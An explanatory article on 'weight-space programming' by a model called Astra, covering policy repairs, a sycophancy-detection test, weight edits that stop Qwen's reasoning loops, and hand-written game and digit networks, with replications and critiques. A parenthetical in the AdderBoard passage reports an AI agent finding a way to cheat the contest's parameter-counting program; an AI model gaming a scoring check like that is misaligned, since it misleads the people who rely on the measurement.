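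The drawback is that somebody has to foresee each situation. Charraut and colleagues write that planners for self-driving cars have traditionally relied on rules or imitation, which both work well in regular driving but struggle in new scenarios. They instead train agents in simulated traffic where the same policy also drives the other vehicles. These agents come close to the best published results on planning benchmarks they weren't specifically trained for. Road traffic is far more varied than a single Kinetix level, but any repair written for one foreseen situation, in code or in weights, can struggle in new ones for the same reason.

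Astra's edit most resembles this last option, since it puts something like a hand-written rule inside the network. The rule is harder to inspect there than in a few lines of code, but the repaired policy is still a single network that runs wherever the old one did, with no extra program to maintain.

An engineer could also use the repaired policy as a starting point and train it further with PPO on wider strips and other ramps. PPO had no successes to learn from before, and the repaired car supplies one in every episode. The hand-set scores might prevent it from learning, though. In the example, "reverse" leads "forward" by 195 points at the start. PPO policies normally convert scores to probabilities with an exponential function, which would give "forward" a chance of less than 1 in 10⁸⁰. The car would never try it, so the engineer would first have to scale down the new weights until the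 car sometimes chose a different action.

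## Finding and repairing faults in language models

Astra could read the car policy as text because the policy had only 171,664 weights, or roughly 700,000 tokens if each weight takes about four. Gemma 3 270M, the smaller of the two language models in experiments 7 and 8, would need more than a billion tokens, far more than fits in a prompt. Astra therefore had to study these models through Python, where it saw only the results of calculations it thought to run.

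### Picking out the sycophantic model

In experiment 7, Astra received two versions of Gemma 3 270M and had to decide which was sycophantic. At first it could analyse the weights but not run either model, and it failed in all four attempts.

Subtracting one model's weights from the other's shows where the two differ, but not which one is sycophantic, because swapping the models only reverses the sign of every difference. Sycophancy appears only in how a model responds to certain kinds of text, so Astra would have had to work out how the differences affect a conversation, and here it had no labelled board to help.

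Takehi and colleagues then relaxed the task. According to Honnibal, Astra could now run the models on up to 16 texts and see their attention patterns, though not their outputs. An attention pattern records how much each attention head draws on each earlier position in the text, as shares that add up to 1. Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and then asks what the capital is. If a head in one model puts 40% of its attention on "Sydney" just before the answer, and the same head in the other model puts 10% there, the first model is more likely to be the sycophant. (These numbers are invented.)

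With the attention patterns, Astra chose correctly in 3 of 3 pairs. Maier points out that guessing would do as well one time in eight, so this is weak evidence. Astra was also no longer reading weights alone, since a model has to run before it has any attention patterns. Interpretability researchers also often choose a text, run the model on it and look at what happens inside. Astra took the same approach to Qwen3.5-0.8B, with many more runs.

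### A direction for looping

Qwen3.5-0.8B has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. In experiment 8, Astra had to improve the model's maths using a Python session, practice problems and, in the most generous version, 50 forward passes. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that 85 of the first 96 practice answers ran to the token limit. The prompt had already named looping as a possible issue, and these runs confirmed it. Astra still had to find where in the network a change would stop the loops.

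Qwen is a transformer that keeps a vector of 1,024 numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each of its 24 layers takes in this vector and adds its output to it. If looping puts the model in a consistently different state, the vector should shift in some direction.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, describes how Astra looked for that direction. It wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair had a piece of productive reasoning and a version of the same reasoning that went round in circles. Astra ran all eight texts through Qwen, recorded the residual stream at one layer, and averaged the vectors separately for the looping and the productive texts. It then subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1:

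u = (m_loop − m_productive) / ‖m_loop − m_productive‖

The two texts in a pair deal with the same problem, so their subject matter should mostly cancel out and leave the repetition. Astra found u in 15 minutes.

### Reversing what two layers write

Each layer ends with a block that has 3,584 internal activations, h₁ to h₃₅₈₄. The block multiplies them by a matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream:

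Wh = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h₃₅₈₄w₃₅₈₄

The columns w_j are fixed vectors of 1,024 numbers, and the activations determine how much of each the layer adds at a given token. To measure how far a column points towards looping, one multiplies it by u entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives u·w_j. Astra changed columns in two layers, 15 and 19, by the rule

w_j → w_j − α(u·w_j)u

A column with two entries instead of 1,024 shows the effect. Let w = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), so u·w = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.

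- With α = 1, the column becomes (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Now u·w = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and the column no longer pushes towards looping.
- With α = 6, it becomes (2, 1) − 12 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−5.2, −8.6). Now u·w = −10, so the column pushes away from looping five times as hard as it used to push towards it.

In both cases, the edit leaves the part of the column perpendicular to u unchanged, so it preserves anything else the column contributed.

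Astra settled on α and on the columns by trial and error, testing each version on a fresh batch of practice problems:

| Columns edited in each layer | α | Practice problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | About 9% |
| All 3,584 | 1 | 33% |
| All 3,584 | 2 | 43% |
| All 3,584 | 3 | 48% |
| 64 | 6 | 55% |

When a random direction replaced u, Qwen solved only 12.5%, so merely disturbing these layers does little. Setting α above 1 probably helped because other layers also write along u, and overshooting in two layers can offset what the others write. Syed's measurements fit this explanation. On looping text, the cosine between the residual stream and u (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) fell from about 0.21 to 0.07 at layer 15 and from about 0.24 to 0.10 at layer 19.

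Astra limited the final edit to the 64 columns in each of the two layers that wrote the most along u on looping text, a total of 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights. Syed compared the edited weights with the originals and confirmed that the edit reverses and amplifies the pattern. Novaknown describes the edit as subtracting the pattern so that the layers can no longer write it, but that would require α = 1.

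The activations still control how much each edited column adds, so the push away from looping varies from token to token. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, a web page that runs the original and edited models side by side, shows that this push is two to four times as large inside loops as in the rest of the same answer. The page also shows that when the edited model processes the text of a recorded loop, it assigns a probability below 90% to 15.9% of the repeated tokens, compared with 0.4% for the original model. A loop lasts only while the model keeps choosing the same continuation, so lower probabilities on even a few tokens give the model chances to leave it. These figures come from only four loops and one control.

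The search for the columns and α took about 8 hours and 28 forward passes. Astra settled on the edit after about 10 hours and spent the last 17 passes retesting it. By contrast, Astra had to make the car repair without any trials.

### Three budgets and a control

Takehi and colleagues ran the experiment once with each of three budgets.

| Forward passes allowed | MATH-500 | Answers that hit the token limit | IFEval |
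|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9% | 93.0% | 21.0% |
| 10 | 12.3% | 87.2% | 49.0% |
| 25 | 14.1% | 86.4% | 39.9% |
| 50 | 48.1% | 33.1% | 62.3% |

The edit from the 50-pass run also raised the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, from 13.8% to 67.1%. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about things like format and length. This has little to do with maths, so the large gain on IFEval suggests that the edit removed a general obstacle.

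There was only one run per budget, so we can't tell how much of the jump at 50 passes was luck. The IFEval score was lower with 25 passes than with 10. But Barry's timeline is some evidence that the budget mattered, because the search for the columns and α alone used more passes than either smaller budget allowed.

Outsiders have reproduced the main result several times. With similar settings, the edited model scored 50.9% on MATH-500 in Barry's test and 52.1% in Syed's, which counted only finished answers. Takehi published the edited model on the sharing site Hugging Face as *RikiyaT/Qwen3.5-0.8B-weight-space-programming*, so anyone can repeat the test.

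As a control, Astra did the same task on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. Before any edit, only 8.5% of the model's answers hit the token limit. Astra's best edit raised the model's MATH-500 score from 6.8% to 7.7%, or by four or five problems out of 500. Astra reported this gain as "not established".

The control supports Takehi and colleagues' modest reading of the Qwen result. They write that fixing loops is not the same as improving a model's maths, because "it lets the model finish answers it could already work out". But this is only one control, on a model a third of Qwen's size, so it can't rule out that some weight edit could add mathematical ability.

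### The same model with thinking switched off

If the loops occur only when Qwen thinks, an obvious repair is to turn thinking off, which is this model's default setting. On 3 November, a day after the post appeared, a GitHub user reported a test of this in an issue on the researchers' log repository. According to Novaknown's account of the issue, the user first repeated the original test and got almost the same result (7.2%, with 93.1% of answers reaching the limit of 32,768 tokens). The user then turned thinking off, applied the settings that Qwen's documentation recommends, and kept the same token limit. The unedited model now scored between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how answers are counted. Only 6 of 2,000 answers reached the limit, compared with about 1,860 before.

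A user can get about as many correct answers from Qwen3.5-0.8B by turning thinking off as by installing Astra's edit. The answers can still be long, and with a limit of 8,000 tokens the score fell to 30.0%.

The researchers' other settings also differed from the recommended ones. For thinking mode, the documentation suggests a temperature of 1.0 and, for competition maths, a limit of 81,920 tokens. Takehi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a token limit less than half as high. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. A low temperature favours the most likely token, which in a loop is usually the one that continues the loop. But a higher temperature may not have fixed the problem, since Syed cites research by Pipis and colleagues in which raising it only partly hid the underlying errors.

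Takehi and colleagues reply that they chose "a reasonable setting where the model loops", and that turning thinking off raises the score but "does not fix the weights". This is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of repair, since a fault in one mode is still a fault, and Astra's ability to fix it has to be tested in that mode. It is a weaker defence of how the post presents the result. The summary at the top gives the rise from 7.9% to 48.1% as the outcome of asking Astra to make the model better at maths, and readers cannot tell from it that the same model could already score about 48% with thinking off.

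The edit may also do slight harm when thinking is off. Jonathan Coletti, who published a replication on Hugging Face, found that it lowered the MATH-500 score in that mode from 45.8% to 43.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the change was −4.3 to −0.1 points, which barely excludes zero. The GSM8K score fell by 1.4 points and the IFEval score by 1.7. With thinking on, Coletti found the same large gain that others had, from 7.4% to 50.2%.

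In Syed's tests in the same mode, the MATH-500 score fell from 41.0% to 37.2%, but GSM8K rose from 55.5% to 57.3%, and HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 34.1% to 36.6%. A small loss on hard maths problems seems likely, but general damage seems unlikely. Some loss would not be surprising, because the edited columns also write along u during ordinary reasoning, though less, and the edit reverses that contribution too.

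### Steering, and a faster way to choose the columns

Wang and colleagues, a group at the University of California San Diego, object to the word "native". They argue that Astra's edit is a special case of activation steering, an established technique in which researchers add a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. The formula for the edit bears this out. If S is the set of edited columns, the layer's new output is

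W′h = Wh − α · (sum over j in S of h_j(u·w_j)) · u

The first term is the original output, and the second is a multiple of u that depends on the current activations. A programmer could get the same effect by leaving the weights alone, calculating the second term at every token, and adding it to the residual stream. The practical advantage of editing the weights is that the repaired model runs on ordinary software without added code.

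In this form, the edit has two parts that can be chosen separately, the direction u and the rule for how hard to push. Astra based the rule on u as well, using u·w_j for each column. Wang and colleagues kept the direction but trained a "sensing vector" to set how hard to push, which made the edit more effective.

They give Astra more credit for the direction itself. Examples would usually have come from Qwen's own looping answers, but Astra wrote short artificial texts instead, which worked substantially better. Goedecke would have written such texts too.

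Barry replaced the slow part of Astra's search with a linear program, a standard type of problem in which a computer finds the lowest-cost solution that satisfies a list of linear conditions. In place of Astra's rule, the program picks a number v_j for each column and adds v_j·u to it. At a token with activations h, this adds v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … times u to the residual stream. Barry labelled tokens from Qwen's own answers as looping or productive, and set these conditions:

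- at looping tokens, the sum must be at most −δ (a strong push away from looping);
- at productive tokens, it must stay between −ε and ε (almost no push);
- of all the solutions, choose the one with the smallest |v₁| + |v₂| + ….

The last condition keeps the number of edited columns low. Suppose there are two columns, with activations (2, 1) at a looping token and (0, 1) at a productive one, and the edit must contribute −4 at the first token and no more than 0.5 in either direction at the second. Setting v = (−2, 0) works, and its absolute values sum to 2. Editing both columns with v = (−1.75, −0.5) also gives −4 at the looping token, but the sum is 2.25. The program therefore edits only the first column. With real data no solution meets every condition, so Barry allowed violations but penalized them.

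Barry limited the edit to eight columns per layer. Each solution took about a minute on a graphics processor.

| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program with Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program with Barry's direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

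(Astra's edit covers 131,072 weights, but rounding left a few of them unchanged.)

The linear program matches Astra's edit with an eighth of the changes. For the last row, Barry found the direction with a simple repetition detector and Qwen's own answers, without any language model's help. The slightly lower maths scores in that row agree with the San Diego group's finding about artificial texts. But both of Barry's edits use the two layers that Astra chose, and Barry tuned the program on 128 separate problems. The prompt had already suggested looping, so Novaknown's conclusion that Astra's real contribution was finding the fault needs some adjustment. Astra added a good direction and two layers where pushing against it worked.

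### Training away the same loops

Gradient descent can also stop the loops, but Syed's comparison shows that it does so differently. Most of Qwen's layers have no biases, so training can't directly add a constant to their output. But a few internal channels barely vary from token to token. One in the first layer averages 2.24, so raising a weight on it by 0.1 adds about 0.22 at every token, just as a bias would. In Syed's edit of 1,398 weights, 64% of the changes fell on four such channels in the first three layers. Most of this edit therefore seems to have the same small effect at every token, whereas Astra's has a stronger effect during loops.

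The two repaired models behave differently as a result. In Syed's tests with the MIT settings, half of the answers from the model with Astra's edit were longer than about 23,000 tokens. That model solved 6.7% of the problems within 4,096 tokens, 27.5% within 16,384 and 52.1% within the full limit. The model with the trained edit solved 39.5% within 4,096 tokens but only 45.7% within the full limit. It finished 88% of its answers and got 52% of those right, while the model with Astra's edit finished 68% and got 77% of those right.

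Syed's controls also show that Astra's edit, at 0.016% of the weights, was not especially small for this fault. When gradient descent could change only 1,398 weights in random positions, it barely helped, and the score was 16.3% with a limit of 4,096 tokens. When it could change 139,750 weights in random positions, about as many as Astra changed, the score reached 43.4%. Syed also mentions a follow-up by Hu and colleagues in which changing 1,023 weights raised the MATH-500 score by 29 points.

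Combining the two methods gave the best result. Syed added an edit of 139,750 weights, trained by gradient descent and applied at half strength, to Astra's edit. The combined model scored 62.2% on MATH-500, well above the unedited model's 44 to 52% with thinking off, and used about half as many tokens per answer as the model with Astra's edit alone. The loops therefore masked some ability that turning off thinking does not recover, though recovering it took both Astra's edit and gradient descent.

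## Writing a game-playing network from the rules alone

Both of Astra's repairs began with a trained network, and most of what the repaired networks could do came from that training. In experiment 5, Takehi and colleagues instead gave Astra a network whose weights were all zero, along with the rules and source code of a game, and asked it to set the weights so that the network would play well. Astra had to think of a way to play and then express it in weighted sums and ReLU units.

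### Turning a procedure into weights

Take again the toy game with the falling ball, where two ReLU units supply the scores for "right" and "left". The ball will land in column b, the paddle is in column p, and a third move, "stay", now has a fixed score:

right = ReLU(b − p)

left = ReLU(p − b)

stay = 0.5

If b = 7 and p = 4, the scores for "right", "left" and "stay" are 3, 0 and 0.5, so the paddle moves right. Three moves later b = p, the first two scores are 0, and "stay" has the highest score. Column numbers are whole numbers, so any fixed score for "stay" between 0 and 1 would work.

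Real game networks receive a grid of zeros and ones, so they first have to convert the grid into column numbers. One layer of weights can do this if every ball input in column c has a weight of c and every paddle input in column c has a weight of −c. With the ball in column 7 and the paddle in column 4, only two inputs are 1, so the weighted sum is 7 − 4 = 3.

In Breakout the ball moves diagonally and bounces off the side walls, so the column it is in now is the wrong target. Suppose it is in column c, h rows above the paddle, and moves one column left for every row it falls. Without a wall it would land in column x = c − h. If it turns round in column 0, it lands in column |x|, which takes two ReLU units to calculate:

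|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

When the ball is in column 2 and six rows up, x is −4. The ball passes through columns 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 and lands in column 4, and the formula gives 0 + 4 = 4. Without the second unit, the paddle would wait in column 0. If the ball instead spent one extra step in the edge column before turning, it would land in column 3. You can tell which happens from the source code, but not from knowing Breakout in general.

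A ball moving right needs another formula (on a board with columns 0 to 9, it is 9 − |9 − (c + h)|), so the network has to choose between two predictions. A very large weight can make the choice. Let m be 1 when the ball is moving right and 0 when it is moving left, which a unit can work out by comparing the ball's column with its previous one. Then a unit in the second layer can calculate

ReLU(|x| − p − 100m)

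While the ball moves left, this is the ordinary distance to the right. When the ball moves right, the −100 outweighs everything else and switches the unit off, so it outputs 0.

The size of the scores also matters if the player samples its moves, as PPO policies do during training. The usual formula for the probability of "right" is

P(right) = e^right / (e^right + e^left + e^stay)

and the other moves have matching formulas. The toy network's scores turn out to be too close together:

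| Position | Scores for right, left, stay | Best move | Chance of the best move | Chance with all scores multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 7, p = 4 | 3, 0, 0.5 | Right | 88% | Almost 100% |
| b = 5, p = 4 | 1, 0, 0.5 | Right | 51% | 99.3% |
| b = p | 0, 0, 0.5 | Stay | 45% | 98.7% |

With the original scores, a paddle in the correct column is more likely to leave it than to stay. Multiplying the output layer's weights and biases by ten keeps the scores in the same order but makes the paddle follow the rule nearly every time. Multiplying them by a hundred removes almost all the remaining errors.

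### Three games, one reply each

The three MinAtar games use a 10×10 grid. In Breakout, the player earns a point for each brick the ball breaks, and the game ends when the paddle misses the ball. In Asterix, the player collects treasure and avoids enemies, both of which cross the board in straight lines. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that shoots enemies, picks up divers and must surface for air.

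Astra replied once per game, without running any code or playing any test games. The Breakout network has two hidden layers of 32 units and 20,486 weights, a total consistent with 600 inputs and six possible moves. Every weight started at zero, so Astra could leave most of them unchanged.

Takehi and colleagues scored each network over 1,000 episodes. Kundu lists these scores beside those of PPO networks trained for 100 million and 500 million steps. Goworek and colleagues later had Astra write new networks for the same games.

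| Game | Astra | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps | Astra, repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 15.8 | 25.3 | 514, 550 and 307 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 | 66 on average |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 | 26 |

The summary at the top of the MIT post mentions only the PPO networks trained for 100 million steps, which Astra beat in all three games. In Seaquest, this result depends heavily on when PPO training stops, because PPO's score rose almost sixteenfold between 100 million and 500 million steps. The 500-million-step network easily beat Astra's, and the gap was wider in the repeat runs. Asterix was close to a draw. The two-point difference in the original experiment means little because there was only one network per game, and Astra came out ahead in the repeat runs.

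Breakout is the spectacular result, with about 20 times the score of the longer-trained PPO network. But Breakout scores magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose each return of the ball breaks one brick. A player who returns each ball with probability q then scores, on average,

q / (1 − q)

A score of 25.3 requires q to be about 96%, and 517.4 requires about 99.8%, so the PPO network misses roughly one ball in 26 and Astra's roughly one in 518. The difference is still large, but the PPO network could clearly play the game. Sampling may also have lowered its score. Maier describes the comparisons as using sampled moves, and a network that gives its possible moves similar scores will sometimes choose a bad move from a good position.

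The PPO score is also weak by published standards. Goworek and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kong, Wu and Zhang in which a tuned PPO scored 679.3 on MinAtar Breakout, more than Astra's network. The set-up and scoring may differ, so the two PPO scores aren't directly comparable, but a 27-fold gap suggests that the MIT baseline had a lot of room to improve. The network's size can't explain the low score, because a network with the same layers scores over 500 with Astra's weights. PPO didn't find such weights with the settings that Takehi and colleagues chose.

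Astra had no chance to correct a mistake, yet it wrote a network that returns the ball hundreds of times in a row. That is impressive, but it doesn't show that writing weights beats reinforcement learning at Breakout.

### Inside the Breakout network

Only 815 of the Breakout network's weights are non-zero, and only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer do anything. According to Goworek and colleagues, two of the six track which way the ball is moving, and the other four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column.

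This is very close to the toy design, which would also need six first-layer units: four for the two landing formulas, one for the paddle's column and one for m. Even a design this simple needs hundreds of weights, because a unit that calculates a position needs a separate weight for almost every cell the ball can occupy.

The network doesn't use the bricks to decide where to move the paddle, so it never aims the ball at the remaining ones. It also doesn't need to predict bounces off bricks, because it recalculates the landing column at every step and can respond as soon as the ball changes direction.

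Astra also used large weights as switches. All the weights leading into the second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000. In a network trained with PPO, nearly every weight is non-zero, the median size is 0.08, and the largest is below 9.

Goworek and colleagues confirmed this account by asking Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to separately translate the network back into Python. The models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Astra finished in about four minutes and Opus in about six. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and they averaged exactly the same score over 1,000 games (502.9). The models could also do this without being told anything about the game, although they used more tokens.

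Astra probably did not recall a Breakout network from its training data, since few people have ever written one by hand. Goworek and colleagues also tested this by changing the game's code to make a version mirrored left to right and an upside-down version. On these, Astra's network for the standard game scored 0.5 and 0.0. New networks that Astra wrote for them averaged 515 on both.

Claude Opus 5.5 can write such networks too, and two of its three attempts at the left-right version scored about 450. But with the MIT post's reasoning settings, in 5 of 9 runs it used its whole output allowance on thinking and never wrote the weights.

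### Why Seaquest resists a written rule

In Breakout, a player can do very well by tracking one ball. The ball's position and direction determine its path, and therefore the correct move. The designer never has to weigh one goal against another, so the only difficulty is getting the geometry right.

Asterix has more moving objects, which arrive at random, but each keeps to its row. A plausible rule is to move towards the nearest treasure and leave any row where an enemy is close. The designer has to decide what "close" means, but a rough guess may be good enough.

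Seaquest has many more such decisions, and they affect one another. The submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, but surfacing without a rescued diver ends the game. Suppose it has oxygen for eight more steps, the surface is six rows up, and the nearest diver is three columns away. Fetching the diver and then surfacing takes nine steps, so the submarine is already lost. A good rule would have sent it for the diver earlier, though it would then have scored fewer points from shooting. How much earlier depends on how often divers appear, how many enemies are in the way, and how many points the submarine would give up.

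The source code specifies how objects appear and move, but the best moment to turn back depends on an average over thousands of possible games, which is very hard to work out in one's head. PPO estimates such averages by playing. This probably explains why more training helped far more in Seaquest than in the other two games, and why Astra's network fell behind. A network can express priorities like these with the same switches as in Breakout, but each "unless" in the rule needs more units, and the designer still has to know where to set the thresholds.

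Astra's first Seaquest network still scored over nine times as much as PPO did after 100 million steps, though its priorities were only rough. An afternoon of trial and error might raise the score further.

### Hand-set weights before language models

People were putting procedures into weights long before language models could. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, traces the practice back to KBANN, a 1994 system by Towell and Shavlik that turned a set of logical rules into a network's structure and starting weights. Two years later, Omlin and Giles showed how to program finite-state automata into recurrent networks. (A finite-state automaton is a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states, like a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked. A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next.)

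Setting weights by hand can also succeed where training usually fails. Lehmann cites Springer and Kenyon's work on the Game of Life, in which simple rules determine which cells on a grid live or die. A very small network with the right weights can run the game exactly, but networks of that size rarely learn to do it. Astra's Breakout network, which outplayed a trained network with the same layers, may be a similar case.

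In 2021, Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a small programming language whose basic operations match what a transformer can do. To reverse a word of n letters, for example, a RASP program makes each position i, counting from zero, select position n − 1 − i and copy the letter there. In "cat", position 0 selects position 2 and gets the "t". An attention head can do the same if its weights make it attend only to the selected position. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that translates RASP programs into transformer weights. They built it so that interpretability researchers could test their methods on networks whose workings they already knew.

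Goedecke points to this kind of work in a footnote on experiment 5, which calls the hand-written networks the most impressive result that the main text skips. If someone can write a task as a simple program, Goedecke argues, we already know that a neural network can carry it out, and that even a person without AI help can choose the weights. One of the two examples is a transformer that somebody made by hand. The other is AdderBoard, a contest to find the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with full accuracy. In October 2026, an AI agent designed an entry with only five adjustable numbers. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports that this took eight minutes and cost $1.05, and that the network got all 10,010 test additions right. (In its next session, the agent found a way to cheat the program that counts the numbers.)

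The similarly named fast weight programmer, which Schmidhuber described in 1992, is a different technique in which one network outputs the weights of another. As *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) explains, gradient descent trains the first network to produce useful weights, whereas in weight-space programming a language model writes the weights itself.

Astra's task was less well defined than that of a compiler such as Tracr, which translates a finished program in a formal language by fixed rules. Lehmann points out that a language model starts from the game's source code, must also invent the strategy, and can't guarantee that the result is correct. People can do this too, as Goedecke says, but rarely without a test run.

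### Maier's compilation argument

Maier reads experiment 5, and the Go network in experiment 6, as compilation. On this view, Astra first designed a program, which for Breakout works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. It then translated the program into weights, much as a compiler translates source code into processor instructions. Maier calls this "a genuine capability" but denies that it is evidence that Astra understands weights produced by training.

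As Maier notes, Takehi and colleagues themselves explain in their post that Astra designed a program and then put it into the network. They also write that Astra reasons about what each part of a network "computes, or should compute", and the disagreement is about whether these are the same ability. A designer deciding what a part should compute can choose the simplest arrangement and give every unit one job, whereas someone working out what a part of a trained network does compute has to understand an arrangement that nobody chose, in which one job may be spread over many units. Takehi and colleagues treat the two as the same ability, and their prediction about the future of optimisation depends on that.

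Most of the evidence since then supports Maier. Astra and Opus 5.5 recovered every decision of the written Breakout network, whereas Astra mostly missed the rules of unfamiliar games when it read trained networks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, also translated Astra's Breakout network into matching Python, although its own attempt at writing one scored only 14. A written network seems easy to read because it is still a program. Ahmed concluded that Opus 5.5 read trained image classifiers by "local arithmetic plus priors", without tracing how information flows through the network.

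Results from older models also show that designing a strategy and translating it into weights are separate skills. Claude Opus 5 could write a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout, but its networks scored only about 31. Similarly, Kimi K3.1 Pro's programs averaged 439, while its networks scored between 19 and 68. In September, Astra and Opus 5.5 added the ability to translate a strategy into weights.

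Lehmann found the same thing after writing 20 new puzzle-like games that no model could have seen. Lehmann gave language models the games' code without some of the levels, and the models had to write networks that could play the missing levels. The best model's networks solved 56% of episodes when the structure was fixed at about 57,000 weights and the model could revise its work up to three times after seeing results. This is good evidence that the skill extends beyond famous games. When the models could also design the network's structure, they wrote what Lehmann calls "programs in network form". In these networks, 93% of the weights the models wrote were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small integers or powers of two.

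The car repair is the best counterexample to Maier's distinction, though that edit may have been a compiled rule added on top of the trained policy. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for weight-space programming, points to a similar distinction, since models could write working control policies into blank networks but lacked the precision to patch existing ones reliably.

So Maier's distinction is valid, though "compiling" can make the work sound more routine than it was. The work was hard because Astra had to keep hundreds of weights consistent with one another without a compiler, calculator or test run. Writing weights directly is still a poor way to get a good Breakout player, since every model's Python programs outscore its networks.

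### Tasks that have no short program

If writing weights is compilation, how well it works should depend on whether a short procedure solves the task. It has worked well on tasks with exact procedures. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), three language models wrote transformers for 13 algorithmic tasks, and 76 of 78 runs produced a network that made no errors on hidden tests. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* reports a written network that steers a real tractor, a task for which engineers already have formulas.

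Recognising handwritten digits is a better test of the limits, because nobody can write down a short rule for what makes a 9. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a digit network, also with two hidden layers of 32 units, and again in one reply without tools or images. Astra's first layer detected strokes, bars, the insides of loops and ink in certain regions. The second layer compared these features with several imagined ways of drawing each digit.

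| Method | Test images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing | About 10% |
| Astra's written networks, average of three | 49.6% |
| Comparing each image with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| The same network, trained on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

The networks recognised between 74% and 86% of the 0s and 1s but only 17% to 23% of the 9s. Overall they got half the digits right, which is far above chance. Astra did equally well on digits turned by 90 degrees, so it wasn't copying a network it remembered. But it did much worse than a method that takes a few lines of code.

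That method used the training images, which Astra hadn't seen, so the comparison partly reflects a difference in information. Astra had to guess how people draw a 9, including how far the strokes wander and how often the loop stays open, whereas training estimates these things from the images. Astra didn't have to make such guesses for Breakout, because the source code contained every fact the rule needed.

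A different architecture helps somewhat. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to set the 5,994 weights of a convolutional network for the same task. Claude could write code to fill in the weights, but Toumbourou did not allow it to fit them to data. In the run that eventually scored best, Claude began with line detectors at four angles and hand-drawn templates of the digits. This first attempt, made before any feedback, classified 71% of the training images correctly.

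Toumbourou recognises the approach from computer vision before deep learning, when researchers designed features by hand and trained only the classifier that used them. In the 1998 paper that introduced this collection of digits, Yann LeCun and colleagues wrote that the accuracy of such a system depended mostly on how good the designer's features were, and that designing them was a daunting task that "must be redone for each new problem".

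## Improving a written network with test runs

Astra had to submit its MinAtar and digit networks without seeing them run, so any wrong guess about when a submarine should surface or how people draw a 9 stayed in the weights. In experiment 6, it could correct such guesses. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra for a network that plays Go on a 9×9 board, let it work in Python, and set budgets of 0 to 50 forward passes. According to Toumbourou, Astra played practice games with the network, analysed those it lost and edited the weights in response.

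### What a Go network has to keep track of

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the points where the board's lines cross, and each tries to control more of the board. The empty points directly next to a stone are its liberties. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group and share their liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. A group with a single liberty is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move.

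An eye is an empty point that a group surrounds. Most versions of the rules forbid a move that leaves the new stone without liberties, unless it captures something. To capture a group with two eyes, the opponent would have to fill both, but can't legally fill either one first, so the group is safe unless its owner fills one of them.

According to Maier, Astra designed a program that tracks liberties, groups in atari and eyes, and compiled it into the network. One layer is enough for the simplest case, a single stone in atari. Let own(p) be 1 if the network's side has a stone at point p, and let opp(p) be 1 if the opponent has one there. Away from the edges of the board, this unit finds a lone opposing stone in atari:

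atari(p) = ReLU(2 × opp(p) + own neighbours − opposing neighbours − 4)

The neighbours are the stones on the four adjacent points.

| At point p | Own neighbours | Opposing neighbours | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing stone with one liberty | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposing stone with two liberties | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty point | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposing stone joined to another | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

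A similar unit finds the simplest kind of eye. It outputs 1 only if p is empty and the network's side has stones on all four adjacent points:

eye(p) = ReLU(own neighbours − own(p) − opp(p) − 3)

Both formulas are the same at every point on the board, except that the constant is smaller at the edges and corners. A convolutional network, the usual choice for Go, would need to store each formula only once. Astra's network has fully connected layers, so each of the 81 points needs its own unit with its own 243 weights, nearly all of them zero. Typing these out would take a long time, but a short Python loop can fill them in.

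Atari is harder to detect in larger groups. In the last row of the table, the stone at p has no liberties of its own but shares those of the stone beside it. If the pair has only one liberty left, it is in atari, but the unit doesn't detect it. Adding a unit for every possible group isn't practical, because a 9×9 board has 144 places for a pair of adjacent stones and 382 for a connected three, and each layer has only 512 units. Adding up the liberties of the separate stones doesn't work either, because both end stones in a bent group of three can touch the same empty point, which would be counted twice.

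One solution is to pass information from stone to stone. Number the points from 1 to 81, and give every stone the highest and the lowest number among its own liberties. Then update each stone's highest number to the highest among itself and the stones joined to it, do the same for the lowest, and repeat. If a group's highest and lowest numbers end up equal, it has exactly one liberty. ReLU units can do these comparisons, since

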